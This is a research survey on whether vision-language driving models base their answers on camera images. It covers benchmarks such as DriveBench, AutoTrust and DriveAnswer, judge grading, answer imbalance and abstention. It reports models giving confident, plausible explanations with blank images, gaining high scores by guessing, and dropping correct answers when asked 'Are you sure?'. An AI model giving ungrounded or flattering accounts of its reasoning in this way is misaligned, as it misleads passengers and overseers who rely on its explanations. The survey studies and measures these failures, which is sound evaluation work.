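One planning question was what the car could do in response to an object at a given position in the rear-left camera's image, and why. The object was a motorcycle, and the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. When given the image, Qwen2-VL misidentified the motorcycle as a nearby stop sign and recommended stopping. The judge gave this answer 43 out of 100.

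Given a black image, the same model wrote that the object was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object on the road". It recommended slowing down or stopping to avoid a collision, and said the car would very probably need to do so because the object was close to its path. The judge gave this answer a score of 77, including 30 of the 40 marks for choosing the right action, although the action was wrong.

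The second explanation is plausible but not grounded. It names a hazard, links it to an action and expresses a degree of confidence, as a careful driver might. The word "likely" hints at uncertainty, but a passenger could not tell from the reply that the model had no picture.

### Damage that stops people but not models

People answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly on clear images, but only 53.3% on darkened images and 33.3% on fogged ones, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 59.0% on clear images, 63.5% on darkened ones and 61.0% on fogged ones. The human figures are rough because they come from a sample of 15 of the 200 moments. Still, GPT-4o did much worse than people on clear images, so it would be surprising if it could read fogged streets that they couldn't. More likely, its score held steady because many of its correct answers never depended on the image.

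A model can also base its answer on the degradation itself. After Xie and colleagues added motion blur to one scene, GPT-4o wrote that the car was driving fast, which they attribute to the blur. The answer scored 100 out of 100 because the car was in fact driving fast. But by the usual definition it was not visually grounded, because added blur is not relevant evidence of speed.

The models seldom mentioned the damage unless the question did. When the researchers named the problem in the question, such as snow, most models' accuracy fell. GPT-4o's fell by 13.0 percentage points in darkness and 14.3 with heavy compression, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 on average. Some replies stated that the image was too poor to determine how an object was moving. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models have some awareness of damage but don't act on it without a prompt. A warning could also make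 a model cautious regardless of the image. Giving the same warning with clean images would show how much of the effect comes from this caution.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy barely changed after the warning. When asked directly what was wrong with an image, the 13-billion-parameter version identified the type of motion blur in 79.8% of cases. Xie and colleagues infer that it could detect damage but still answered from general knowledge. But it scored only 15.5% for objects or water on the lens and for transmission errors, so it may have tended to answer blur whatever the damage.

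### Why guesses scored well

Most cars drive straight on most of the time. In DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour, "going straight" is the correct answer in about 78.6% of cases. A test's overall accuracy is

accuracy = Σ (share of questions with answer *a*) × (accuracy on those questions)

Suppose one program always answers "going straight", and another reads the scene well enough to be right 75% of the time whatever the car is doing. On data like DriveLM's, they score

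constant answer: 0.786 × 100% + 0.214 × 0% = 78.6%

scene reader: 0.786 × 75% + 0.214 × 75% = 75%

The program that ignores the images and always gives the same answer scores higher than the one that reads the scene. If the test is rebalanced so that each of four answers is correct equally often, the constant answer scores 25%, while the program that reads the scene still scores 75%. Training on the original data makes the problem worse, because a model can lower its error by memorising the common answer. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, where most actions are stopping or going ahead.

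DriveBench uses 200 moments chosen to even out the answers to its behaviour questions. With clean images, GPT-4o scored 25.5% on these questions and the large Qwen2-VL 23.0%, while people scored about two-thirds. Both models were at the level of chance, so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose when the images were blacked out. GPT-4o's small fall to 24.0% is therefore little evidence of whether it used the images, and mainly shows that it could not do this task.

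The rebalancing was less thorough for perception. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% with clean, damaged and black images, apparently because they always answered "going ahead", so that answer must be correct for half the questions. GPT-4o scored 59.0%, which is 26 points above the 33% expected from random guessing but only nine points above always answering "going ahead".

The wording of the questions also gives clues to the answers. Each perception question identifies an object by the camera that shows it and its position in the picture, such as slightly right of centre in the rear view. A vehicle there is probably following the car and going straight. Without images, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's answers varied with these positions, so it could do better than by always giving the same answer.

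Other driving datasets have the same weakness. *MMDrive* (2025) lists earlier results on NuScenes-QA, a large set of questions about driving scenes. A model that received only the questions answered 53.4% of them correctly, including 79.6% of those about whether something was present.

GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the multiple-choice answers and was instructed to give 50 marks for the correct option and up to 50 for the explanation. GPT-4o chose the right behaviour in 25.5% of cases, which should contribute about 0.255 × 50 = 12.8 points to its average grade of 45.4. If the judge followed its instructions, the other 32.6 points came from the explanations. With black images, the same calculation gives 38.0 points for explanations, so GPT-4o's explanations received higher marks when it could not see the scene.

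The judge's score also depended on how much information it was given about the scene. In one example, GPT-4o's answer was to slow down or stop for a truck, while the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. GPT-4o's answer scored 86 when the judge had only the two answers and the grading instructions, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

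Measures of word overlap had a different fault in that they favored answers phrased like the reference. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order. On planning, DriveLM-Agent scored 53.1 with images and 46.8 without, while GPT-4o scored 6.5 with images. DriveLM-Agent had learned the reference answers' phrasing from its training data. GPT-4o wrote longer answers in its own words, and the judge rated them higher. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* makes the same criticism of word-overlap scores.

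### Limits of the study

DriveBench provides little evidence about video. Each question concerns a single moment, and Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended heavily on what happened before or after it. They found some cases too hard to judge from a still, such as a turning car with a faint indicator light. A video-language model might get such a case right by comparing frames. It might also compensate for one black frame by using the frames around it, but DriveBench does not test this.

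The researchers also favoured questions that GPT-4o could read correctly. This should have helped GPT-4o when it had images, which makes it more striking that the images gave it almost no advantage. But this selection makes the set a poor sample of ordinary traffic and a poor basis for ranking GPT-4o against other models. Two of the study's tables also give different black-image behaviour grades for three models. For the smaller Qwen2-VL, one gives 54.5 and the other 46.9.

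Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they used only DriveLM and did not test models that output a driving path. A case in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) suggests that their result may not apply to such models. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle ahead, a VLA slowed down when it had its camera images, even with 75% of the visual data removed, but drove on when it had none. This is one moment in one scenario, but the vehicle in the images clearly affected the path.

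### AutoTrust and the question "Are you sure?"

A month before DriveBench, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) released *AutoTrust*, which tests driving models for truthfulness, safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. To test truthfulness, they asked six models questions about single front-camera pictures, then asked whether the models were sure of their answers. They did not remove the images in this part.

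On questions with fixed answers, two general models scored highest, GPT-4o mini with 56.1% and LLaVA-1.6 with 54.1%. Four models trained specially on driving data scored between 32.9% and 51.1%. On open questions, GPT-4o mini's grade was 98.2% of the reference answers' grade. Hua and colleagues take the gap between the two formats as a sign that models struggle with the details of a scene. The gap may also reflect lenient grading, since the judge, GPT-4o, gave marks for helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy.

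To measure how well the models judged their own answers, they used

uncertainty accuracy = (correct and sure + wrong and unsure) / all answers

A model can do well on this by doubting everything. DriveLM-Challenge, one of the specialised models, answered 48.47% of the questions from one dataset correctly, and its uncertainty accuracy there was 51.53%. The two figures add up to 100%, and the model was never confident when wrong, so it must have expressed doubt about every answer. A passenger could not use those doubts to tell which answers were wrong. But on DriveLM's own questions, the model usually expressed confidence when it was right and doubt when it was wrong.

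The study's text calls GPT-4o mini the most overconfident model, with about 45% of its answers both wrong and confident. That can't be right, because only 43.9% of its answers were wrong. The study's table gives 45.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 28.0% for GPT-4o mini. If all the averages cover the same questions, these figures imply that LLaVA-1.6 was confident in about 99% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini in 67% of its correct answers and 64% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o mini's confidence was therefore almost no guide to whether an answer was correct.

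Hua and colleagues also put a false statement in front of each question. On a set of Japanese driving scenes, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 26.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 71.7% to 40.0%. The conversations with planted falsehoods showed the same weakness.

On DashBench in 2026, models with special driving training again did worse than the best general ones. But training on WaymoQA greatly improved a general model's answers about dangerous moments, so the weakness of the 2024 specialists doesn't mean that driving data is harmful. Narrow training may be a large part of the problem, since Dolphins, which was trained on BDD data, was the best specialist in *AutoTrust* but got some of DriveBench's lowest grades on nuScenes scenes. Later experiments also found that some models abandon correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", so a reply of "no" may be a response to social pressure as much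 as a report of uncertainty.

### Newer models

In *DriveRX*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced an 8-billion-parameter driving model of the same name and reran DriveBench's tests with clean and damaged images. The table shows grades with clean images and average grades with damaged ones.

| | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5 → 45.4 | 52.3 → 50.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 55.0 → 54.0 |
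| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 31.9 → 27.2 | 42.3 → 47.1 | 55.7 → 58.0 | 47.4 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 37.6 → 32.3 | 54.9 → 50.5 | 77.2 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 51.7 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 39.4 → 35.6 | 50.9 → 49.7 | 82.2 → 78.4 | 50.7 → 52.0 |
| DriveRX | 32.9 → 29.9 | 52.2 → 48.3 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 62.0 → 55.2 |

The newer models also lost little when the images were damaged. GPT-4o's grades were up to ten points higher than those in the original study, but one shouldn't compare grades across the two studies, even though both teams used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Diao and colleagues did not repeat the test with black images, so it is unclear whether the newer models kept their grades by reading the damaged images or by guessing.

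DriveRX's high behaviour grade doesn't settle this either. The researchers trained it by rewarding answers that another language model graded highly, partly for logic and clarity. Compared with the model they started from, its behaviour grade rose by 11.5 points but its perception grade by only 1.5. They attribute the small perception gain to the old image encoder. Whatever the cause, most of the improvement in behaviour probably didn't come from better recognition of what was in the picture.

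A 2025 competition used DriveBench as its starting point. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* that the winning team scored 61.0 overall, compared with 43.5 for an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL. In the final round, the team's system answered every question about image damage correctly, compared with 81.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, but it answered only 53.1% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly, compared with 78.6% for Qwen2.5-VL. Teams can evidently train a model to recognise damage without making it better at reading the scene. The competition did not test models without images.

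Some newer tests try to make guessing harder. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested whether models could apply the traffic rules of six countries. The models had to work out the country from clues such as road signs and number plates, and the researchers tried to word the questions so that the text did not give away the answer. Some of the wrong options would be right in another country, so a general idea of how cars behave is not enough. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the errors they analysed to gaps in the models' knowledge of local rules, not to misreading the picture, so a wrong answer on this test does not by itself show that a model ignored the images.

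In 2026, Gangisetty and colleagues found that models including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 often made confident recommendations even when given blank images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a similar error with the image present, in which a model reported construction work where there was none. The researchers attribute this error to the model's language prior.

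These results are about open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable. Ramabadran and colleagues' test with a real car is some evidence that the stronger models use their images, since GPT-6 Astra could hardly have steered round a course of cones by guessing. But it did not have to explain its steering, so the test does not show whether its explanations would be based on the same frames.

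Black images also make it unusually easy to recognise that evidence is missing. On the road, the camera usually works, but whatever would explain the braking may be hidden behind a van or outside the picture. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests something closer to this by asking the same question with and without the evidence needed to answer it.

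## Tests of whether a model knows what evidence it needs

A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about which evidence supports its answer, or about whether it has seen enough to answer. Suppose a model sees a single still of a van at the kerb and is asked whether the van is moving. "It is parked" may well be true, but a still can't establish it. Explanations of driving often imply claims about what the frames showed. For example, "The car braked because the pedestrian was walking into the road" implies that the frames showed her walking. Researchers can check such claims by controlling which views a model receives.

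### The same question with and without the evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, introduces DriveAnswer, a set of 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. Each question comes in two versions, one with all the views needed to answer it and one with at least one of those views missing. The street, the question and the true answer are the same in both, but the model should answer the first version and abstain, or decline to answer, on the second because the evidence is insufficient.

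The missing evidence is harder to notice than in DriveBench's black images because the researchers do not blur or darken any picture. In about 60% of the reduced versions, everything the question mentions is still visible. The missing evidence may be an earlier frame or a second camera's view.

One example pair uses the question "Is the pedestrian stationary or moving throughout the sequence?" The full version has frames from several moments, while the reduced version has too few to show movement. If the pedestrian is walking, a model passes the pair only if it answers "moving" with the full set of frames and abstains with the reduced set. A model that answers "moving" both times fails, even though the answer is correct, because the reduced set doesn't support it.

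The strictest score also requires the model to find the evidence. In separate prompts, it has to state which image shows the pedestrian and draw a box around her. A box counts if

area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either box ≥ 0.5

If the reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 50 × 100 = 5,000. The ratio is 0.6, which passes. At 20 pixels too far, the ratio is 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, which fails. If the question requires two boxes, both must pass. The pair fails the joint test if any box fails, even if the model answered and abstained correctly.

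The main test has 2,830 pairs from 38 scenes. The table shows the results, in per cent, for five models that were not trained on the task.

| | Right answer with full evidence | Abstained with reduced evidence | Both | Both, and located the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 | 7.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 | 0.04 |
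| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last column are a poor measure of whether the models know what evidence they need, because the bottom three models drew an acceptable box for fewer than 0.5% of the visible objects and may have been unable to give coordinates in the required form. The "both" column is more informative. If Qwen3-VL's successes on the two versions were independent, it would pass 0.548 × 0.493 = 27% of the pairs. It passed only 17%, because it tended to answer some kinds of question and abstain on others, whatever the views contained.

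Questions about movement, which make up 39% of the test, are the clearest case. Qwen3-VL answered 83.2% of them correctly with full evidence but abstained on only 1.7% when the evidence of movement was missing. InternVL3.5, Molmo2-ER and LLaVA-OneVision also abstained on fewer than 5%, while Gemma abstained on 44.7%. Most of these models will therefore state whether someone is moving even when they have no way to tell, and many explanations of braking depend on that judgment.

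The opposite problem, unnecessary abstention, appeared in questions about whether another camera could reveal an object's identity. Qwen3-VL abstained on 48% of these when it was given that camera's picture. With the picture included, all five models' wrong answers were abstentions, so the questions probably had only one other answer. If so, this part of the test is close to a yes-or-no question about whether the extra picture helped.

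A seventh group of questions, which the researchers score separately, asks whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. On the 161 reduced versions, four of the models never abstained and LLaVA-OneVision abstained four times. These low counts don't necessarily show that the models failed to notice missing evidence, because a driver who can't tell what a pedestrian is about to do still has to act, and slowing down is a sensible response to the uncertainty. Also, always choosing "slow" would be right on 77% of the full versions.

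The pairs seem sound. A reviewer checked 120 of them and agreed in 117 cases that the full version was sufficient and, also in 117 cases, that the reduced version was not.

### What models learn from training on such pairs

The researchers then trained Gemma and Qwen3-VL on pairs from other scenes. The objective gave equal weight to both versions:

loss = ½ [loss for the true answer, given full evidence + loss for "abstain", given reduced evidence]

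This alone raised the share of pairs on which Gemma both answered and abstained correctly from 44.35% to 81.20%, and Qwen3-VL's share from 17.42% to 82.86%. Gemma's unsupported answers fell from 30.42% to 0.42%. Its joint score, which also requires locating the evidence, reached 42.79%. Adding practice at drawing boxes raised the joint score to 62.37%, and adding an objective that directly compared the two versions raised it to 63.29%. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance, since with only 38 test scenes the 95% interval for the final score is about 56% to 70%.

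Gains this large suggest that the models had mostly lacked practice in abstaining, not the ability to do so. However, they may have learned a shortcut, such as abstaining on any question about movement that comes with a single image. Reduced versions often have fewer images, and the prompt includes the camera and time of each one. That rule works for single images, but it would fail if the model had ten frames and a lorry hid the pedestrian in nine of them.

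The researchers removed all the images to check for clues in the text, but they tested only the untrained Gemma this way. It abstained on 96% of the questions that were answerable with full evidence, so the wording and camera labels provided few clues to a model that had not trained on them. It is unknown whether the trained models could pass by using the labels.

Even after training, some evidence was hard for Gemma to find. It passed the joint test on 29.68% of pairs for questions about how two road users' relative positions changed over time, compared with 82.26% for questions about where things were. An explanation such as "The car braked because the gap to the van was closing" depends on evidence about changes in relative position.

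The joint score also does not measure faithfulness, as the researchers acknowledge. The model answers in response to one prompt and draws its boxes in response to another, so a correct box does not show that the model based its answer on the pedestrian inside it.

### Naming the camera that supports an answer

In *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (June 2026), Wang, Choi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested whether models can identify their evidence at a coarser level, by camera. They published 122 questions about 73 nuScenes scenes in which road users might come into conflict. The questions concern causes, what would happen if something changed, and what someone is about to do. Each comes with stills that six cameras took at the same moment. Annotators identified the camera with the most direct evidence and discarded questions for which several cameras were equally good.

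Wang and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, the model saw all six pictures and only had to name the right camera. In the second, it saw only that camera's picture and answered the question. In the third, it saw all six pictures and had to name the camera and answer the question in a single reply. The table gives the percentages for multiple-choice answers.

| | Named the right camera | Answered correctly when given the right picture | Camera and answer both right |
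|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemini | 74.1 | 89.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 61.6 | 66.4 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 12.6 | 78.7 | 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL answered almost four-fifths of the questions correctly when given the right picture, but it could hardly ever pick that picture from the six. The other models did much better, but their scores are less impressive than they look because the front camera was usually the right choice. Judging from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report, it was right for 88 of the 122 questions, so always naming it would score 72%, more than any of the open models and only two points less than Gemini. On the 26 questions that depended on a side view, Claude named the right camera 46% of the time and Gemini, the best of the six models,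 58%.

The wording of a question can also reveal which camera shows the evidence. One question asks which visible constraints make moving to the right more feasible than continuing straight on. Anyone could guess from this that the evidence is in front of the car, so a model that names the front camera may have relied on where such evidence usually is, without using the picture.

Wang and colleagues take the drop from the middle column to the last as a sign that finding the right view is a major obstacle to answering. But part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the last column requires two correct responses instead of one. They also count 192 cases out of 732 in which a model gave the right answer but named the wrong camera, and treat these as possible shortcuts. But the answers and the camera choices came from separate runs. When the model answered, it had only the right camera's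 picture, so it can't have relied on the wrong one. A fair count would use the replies that contained both a camera and an answer.

The models were also poor at recognising when no camera was good enough. The study describes five such questions, although its percentages imply six. GPT-5.4, Gemini, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL chose a camera every time, and the other two each declined once.

### Predicting the effect of missing views

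When a model names a camera as evidence for its answer, we can test whether that evidence mattered by removing or restoring it. In September 2026, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim did this with ten models in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They gave each model half of its usual input and asked for its answer, the answer it would give with both halves, and whether the half it had was sufficient. They then supplied both halves and asked again.

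They define two rates:

predicted change = share of cases in which the answer the model says it would give differs from its current answer

executed change = share of cases in which the answer it gives with everything differs from its current answer

The question about moving to the right is also in this study. One option cites a truck and workers narrowing the lane, and another cites a red light farther ahead. A model without the front camera might choose the red light and predict that it would choose it again, then choose the truck when given all six cameras. This would count towards executed change but not predicted change. The researchers compare the model only with itself, so it doesn't matter whether either answer is correct.

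The driving task used the 55 questions from the Waterloo set that had published answers. The six cameras were divided into two groups of three, so the withheld half was always a set of pictures. The other tasks were to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, to decide from a formula and a graph whether a function is even or odd, and to work out the maximum flow through a network from a table and a drawing. Ten models, four tasks and two halves to withhold made 80 settings. The table gives the median across each task's 20 settings.

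| | Predicted change | Executed change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Even or odd function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Executed change was larger in 78 of the 80 settings, and no answer changed in the other two. The driving task has only 55 questions, so 1.8% is one question and 28.7% is about 16. For one model, if 16 of the 55 answers changed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 42%. The decisive camera nearly always faced forwards, so the task mainly tests whether a model knows that it is missing the view ahead.

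The two rates can differ even when a model judges its own uncertainty perfectly, so a gap does not by itself prove poor self-knowledge. For example, a model might correctly estimate that each of its answers has a 60% chance of staying the same once the other cameras are added, with the remaining 40% spread over three other options. Its best prediction is then "no change" every time, so its predicted change would be 0% and its executed change 40%. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking for the probability of a change instead of a single predicted answer.

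The question about sufficiency is fairer to the models, because they could say that the other half of the input would change their answer even if the new answer they predicted was the same as the old one. On the driving task, they called their input insufficient in a median of 16.5% of cases, far more often than they predicted a new answer. When they called it insufficient, the answer nearly always changed (the median was 100%). They gave this warning for a median of 58.6% of the answers that changed. On film genres, they gave it for only 13.9% of the changes. The answer changed far more often than not on that task, so "sufficient" was usually wrong, and the missing warnings can't be explained by changes being unlikely.

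This test and DriveAnswer can also score the same reply in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 94.5% of the driving questions correctly with six cameras. With three, it answered 85.5% or 90.9% correctly, depending on which three, although each group lacked the decisive camera for about half the questions. It must have guessed some of those answers or inferred them from other clues. If the model called its three cameras sufficient and its answer then stayed the same, Javadov and colleagues count the claim as right. DriveAnswer would count the answer as an error if the model lacked the necessary evidence.

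The researchers also reversed the test. They showed a model all six camera views, asked what it would have answered from each group of three, and compared these predictions with its actual answers. When models claimed that only one group would have led them to the same answer, that group contained the annotated evidence in 97.3% of cases. But they claimed this for 57.6% of the questions, while it was true in the actual runs for only 35.9% of all questions. Either group alone produced the same answer more often than the models claimed. The models were good at identifying the relevant evidence but worse at judging whether they had needed it. An explanation that cites the truck ahead may therefore identify the right part of the scene even though the model would have given the same answer without seeing the truck.

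### Whether the prompt produces the result

These self-reports may depend on how researchers ask for them. In the prompts for films, functions and networks, researchers told the model to repeat its answer if the missing input would add nothing, and described this as the expected reply. The driving prompt included a milder version of this instruction. The model might therefore have predicted little change only because it was following the instruction.

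Javadov and colleagues tested this with four other wordings on two of the larger open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. One wording dropped the hint. Another was more neutral and asked the questions in a different order. A third presented a new answer and an unchanged answer as equally expected, and the last reversed the order of "sufficient" and "insufficient".

The objection was partly right. On film genres, dropping the hint raised the median predicted change from 10.3% to 32.0%. On the driving task, dropping it left the median at 6.7%, but the neutral wording raised it to 14.8%. Median executed change was still higher, at 68.8% for films and 25.7% for driving. Across all tasks and new wordings, executed change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equalled it in 8 and fell below it in 4. The finding that executed change is higher is therefore fairly robust, but the size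 of the gap depends on the wording. On the driving task, the neutral wording narrowed the gap between the medians from 19.0 to 10.9 points, and in at least one setting a new wording made predicted change the larger of the two.

Asking for a self-report can also change a model's answer. On the driving task, the longer prompt used to request one changed a median of 19.0% of the open models' answers from three cameras, even though the pictures were the same. The researchers had used the longer prompt with half the input and a shorter one with the full input, so some of the executed change could have come from the change of prompt. When they recalculated the executed change using the same prompt for both, it was 32.7% for the eight open models with the longer prompt and 26.2% with the shorter one, compared with 0.9% predicted.

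It is still unclear how much of the change was due to what the restored pictures showed, because adding any three images might affect a model's output. Adding three irrelevant pictures, such as duplicates of those it already had, would provide a baseline.

The test covered recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 35 billion parameters. But the main results come from runs without extended reasoning, because with it some models used up their output limit before answering. The researchers repeated the test with reasoning on the two smallest Gemma models. On the driving task, the median gap grew from 30.8 to 37.0 points, so reasoning did not help there. This result is weak evidence about how reasoning would affect GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5.

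### How often models decline, and when they should guess

The Alberta researchers proposed that a model should not offer a false explanation when it cannot answer. How well models can do this depends heavily on whether the prompt gives them the option to say they cannot answer. In November 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* with ten video-language models and 1,721 questions about household and first-person videos. The clips do not show driving, but they have gaps that also occur in traffic, such as an object out of frame, a label too small to read, or an event after the clip ends.

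When the prompt asked only for a brief answer, the models declined between 3% and 48% of the unanswerable questions, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declining the most. When the prompt also allowed a guess or a refusal, they declined between 33% and 88%. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose from 10.6% to 86.8%, so how often a model declines can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

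A hedged guess is sometimes better than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues include a middle category of questions, where the answer is not visible but a clue narrows it down, and the right response is a guess that admits its uncertainty. Passengers often need such guesses too. If a van hides the traffic light but the cars in the next lane are stopping, "probably a red light" is more useful than no answer. With the prompt that allowed guesses, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a good hedged guess on 49.8% of these questions, while Qwen3-VL did so on 1.6% and refused 51.3%. DriveAnswer has no such category, so a sensible hedged guess would count there as a failure to abstain.

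Every model declined unanswerable questions less often when they asked why something happened. On the first-person videos, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL declined 36.0% of these "why" questions and 81.3% of the other unanswerable questions. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 66.7% and 78.0%. A "why" question is easy to answer without evidence because common sense nearly always suggests some reason. Most requests to explain driving are "why" questions, so overall refusal rates probably overstate how often a model would decline to explain a manoeuvre.

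Training can make a model more likely to refuse or more likely to guess. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to refuse whenever the answer was not visible, and it refused 91.6% of the questions that called for a guess and 15.7% of those it could have answered. Training it to guess when there was a clue raised its good guesses from 1.6% to 40.4% and kept refusals of answerable questions at about 2%. But it also lowered refusals of unanswerable "why" questions from 70.7% to 41.3%. A car company that trained a model this way would get more useful guesses but also, it seems, more unsupported explanations.

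A good abstention score has to combine precision and recall, so that it penalises both unjustified abstentions and failures to abstain when warranted. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measures both on spatial questions about images. When objects blocked the view, no model scored above 55% on both. Some models abstained often but on the wrong questions, while others abstained more selectively and missed most of the questions that warranted it.

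Researchers can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities of a model's words and from how much the relevant part of the image contributed, instead of asking the model whether it has seen enough. Mammen and colleagues did this for five models on several sets of driving questions and measured how often the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one (chance is 50%). On questions from French driving theory tests, the results ranged from only 49.0% to 56.6%. On questions about nuScenes scenes, they ranged from 51.7% to 67.0%, and glare reduced LLaVA-OneVision's result from 64.7% to 52.1%.

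A model's confidence can be close to its accuracy on average and still not help identify its wrong answers. DriveFusionQA, which was trained specifically for driving questions, had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the five models on the theory tests. Yet its ranking score there was 49.0%, so a car that showed a warning whenever the model's confidence was low would have flagged right and wrong answers about equally often.

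## Comparisons with explanations of text-only models

Text-only models also give confident reasons that may have little to do with how they reached their answers. Some of the faults found in the tests so far are therefore not specific to video. Comparing text-only models with video-language models helps separate the problems of written explanations in general from those that video introduces.

A text-only model can quote its evidence. Atakishiyev and colleagues gave ChatGPT a radiology report and asked whether the patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. ChatGPT answered yes and cited a loss of folds and slight wall thickening in the last part of the small intestine. Both findings are in the report, so a reader can check them quickly. ChatGPT also wrote that the lack of nearby inflammation suggested a chronic rather than acute condition. A doctor can compare this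 statement with the report and see that it is an inference, not a quoted finding.

An explanation of a video can't quote its input the way an explanation of a text can. Suppose a model outputs "The car braked because the cyclist wobbled." The model may have mistaken a moped for a bicycle. It may have detected the right movement but described it badly, if the cyclist was steering around a drain. Or the description may be right and the reasoning wrong, because the car was braking for a speed bump. The sentence is the same in all three cases. An engineer can check the recording to find out which it was, but a passenger can rarely replay the scene, and the car has already passed the cyclist by the time she has read the explanation.

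Even in text, a correct quotation only shows that the evidence appears in the report. ChatGPT could have based its diagnosis on other words in the report and picked the quotations afterwards.

### Three ways to explain a decision

Atakishiyev and colleagues compared three methods of explanation on medical texts. On driving video they used only the simplest, asking the model to justify its answer. This method needs no adaptation for video, but it can fail badly. In one of their medical examples, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong diagnosis and a false explanation for it.

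LIME, the second method, tests the model from outside. It hides random words in the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

model's score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that word matters. When Atakishiyev and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that had judged a chest report normal, the word "no" got the largest weight. This makes sense because the report contained phrases such as "no pleural effusion". An engineer can also see from this weight that the classifier might misread a report that said "no doubt about the fracture".

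The formula is only an approximation. In "no pleural effusion", the word "no" matters because "effusion" follows it, and a sum of separate weights can't express this.

The first difficulty with video is choosing what to hide. A word usually means something by itself, but a patch of 14 by 14 pixels may contain only a quarter of a brake light. If a traffic light covers four patches in each of VideoLLaMA 2's eight frames, and LIME hides each patch with a probability of one half, it will hide the whole light in about one of every four billion copies, so the model will practically never be tested without the light. Researchers could hide whole objects across all frames instead, but they would need another model to find the objects, and that model might miss an important one.

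Motion is even harder to remove from the input because it isn't in any single frame. Deleting "slowly" from a sentence leaves a sentence that doesn't specify speed. Repeating one frame eight times removes the motion from a clip, but the result looks like a street where everything is parked. The model's answer might then change because the cars look parked, not because information about motion is missing.

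The third method is select-then-predict, or rationale extraction, in which one network selects words and a second decides from those words alone. This guarantees that the second network's decision depends only on the selected words, which neither self-justification nor LIME can guarantee. But the method doesn't reveal why the first network chose those words. The first network reads the whole report, so it could in principle form its own diagnosis and pass it on through its choice of words.

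A video version could select a few frames and answer only from those. The guarantee would still hold, but the explanation would be less specific, because a selected phrase such as "loss of folds" names one finding, while a selected frame may contain a red light, a pedestrian and a queue. Selecting a small region of the frame would make the explanation more specific but remove context. A close crop from a single frame doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the car's lane or whether she is walking.

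*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2025) is less restrictive. It splits a model's reasoning into separate statements, looks for visual evidence for each, and removes or corrects the unsupported ones before giving a final answer. This could catch an invented pedestrian, but checking that the reasoning is correct doesn't make it faithful.

### Dividing the credit between words and pictures

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to divide the credit for a result among the inputs that produced it. Let v be a model's accuracy with a given set of inputs. With only two inputs, the text's credit is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when the video is already there:

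credit for text = ½ [v(text) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(video)]

Suppose accuracy is 0.25 with neither input, 0.60 with text, 0.35 with video and 0.75 with both. These figures are invented. The credits are

text: ½ (0.60 − 0.25) + ½ (0.75 − 0.35) = 0.375

video: ½ (0.35 − 0.25) + ½ (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.125

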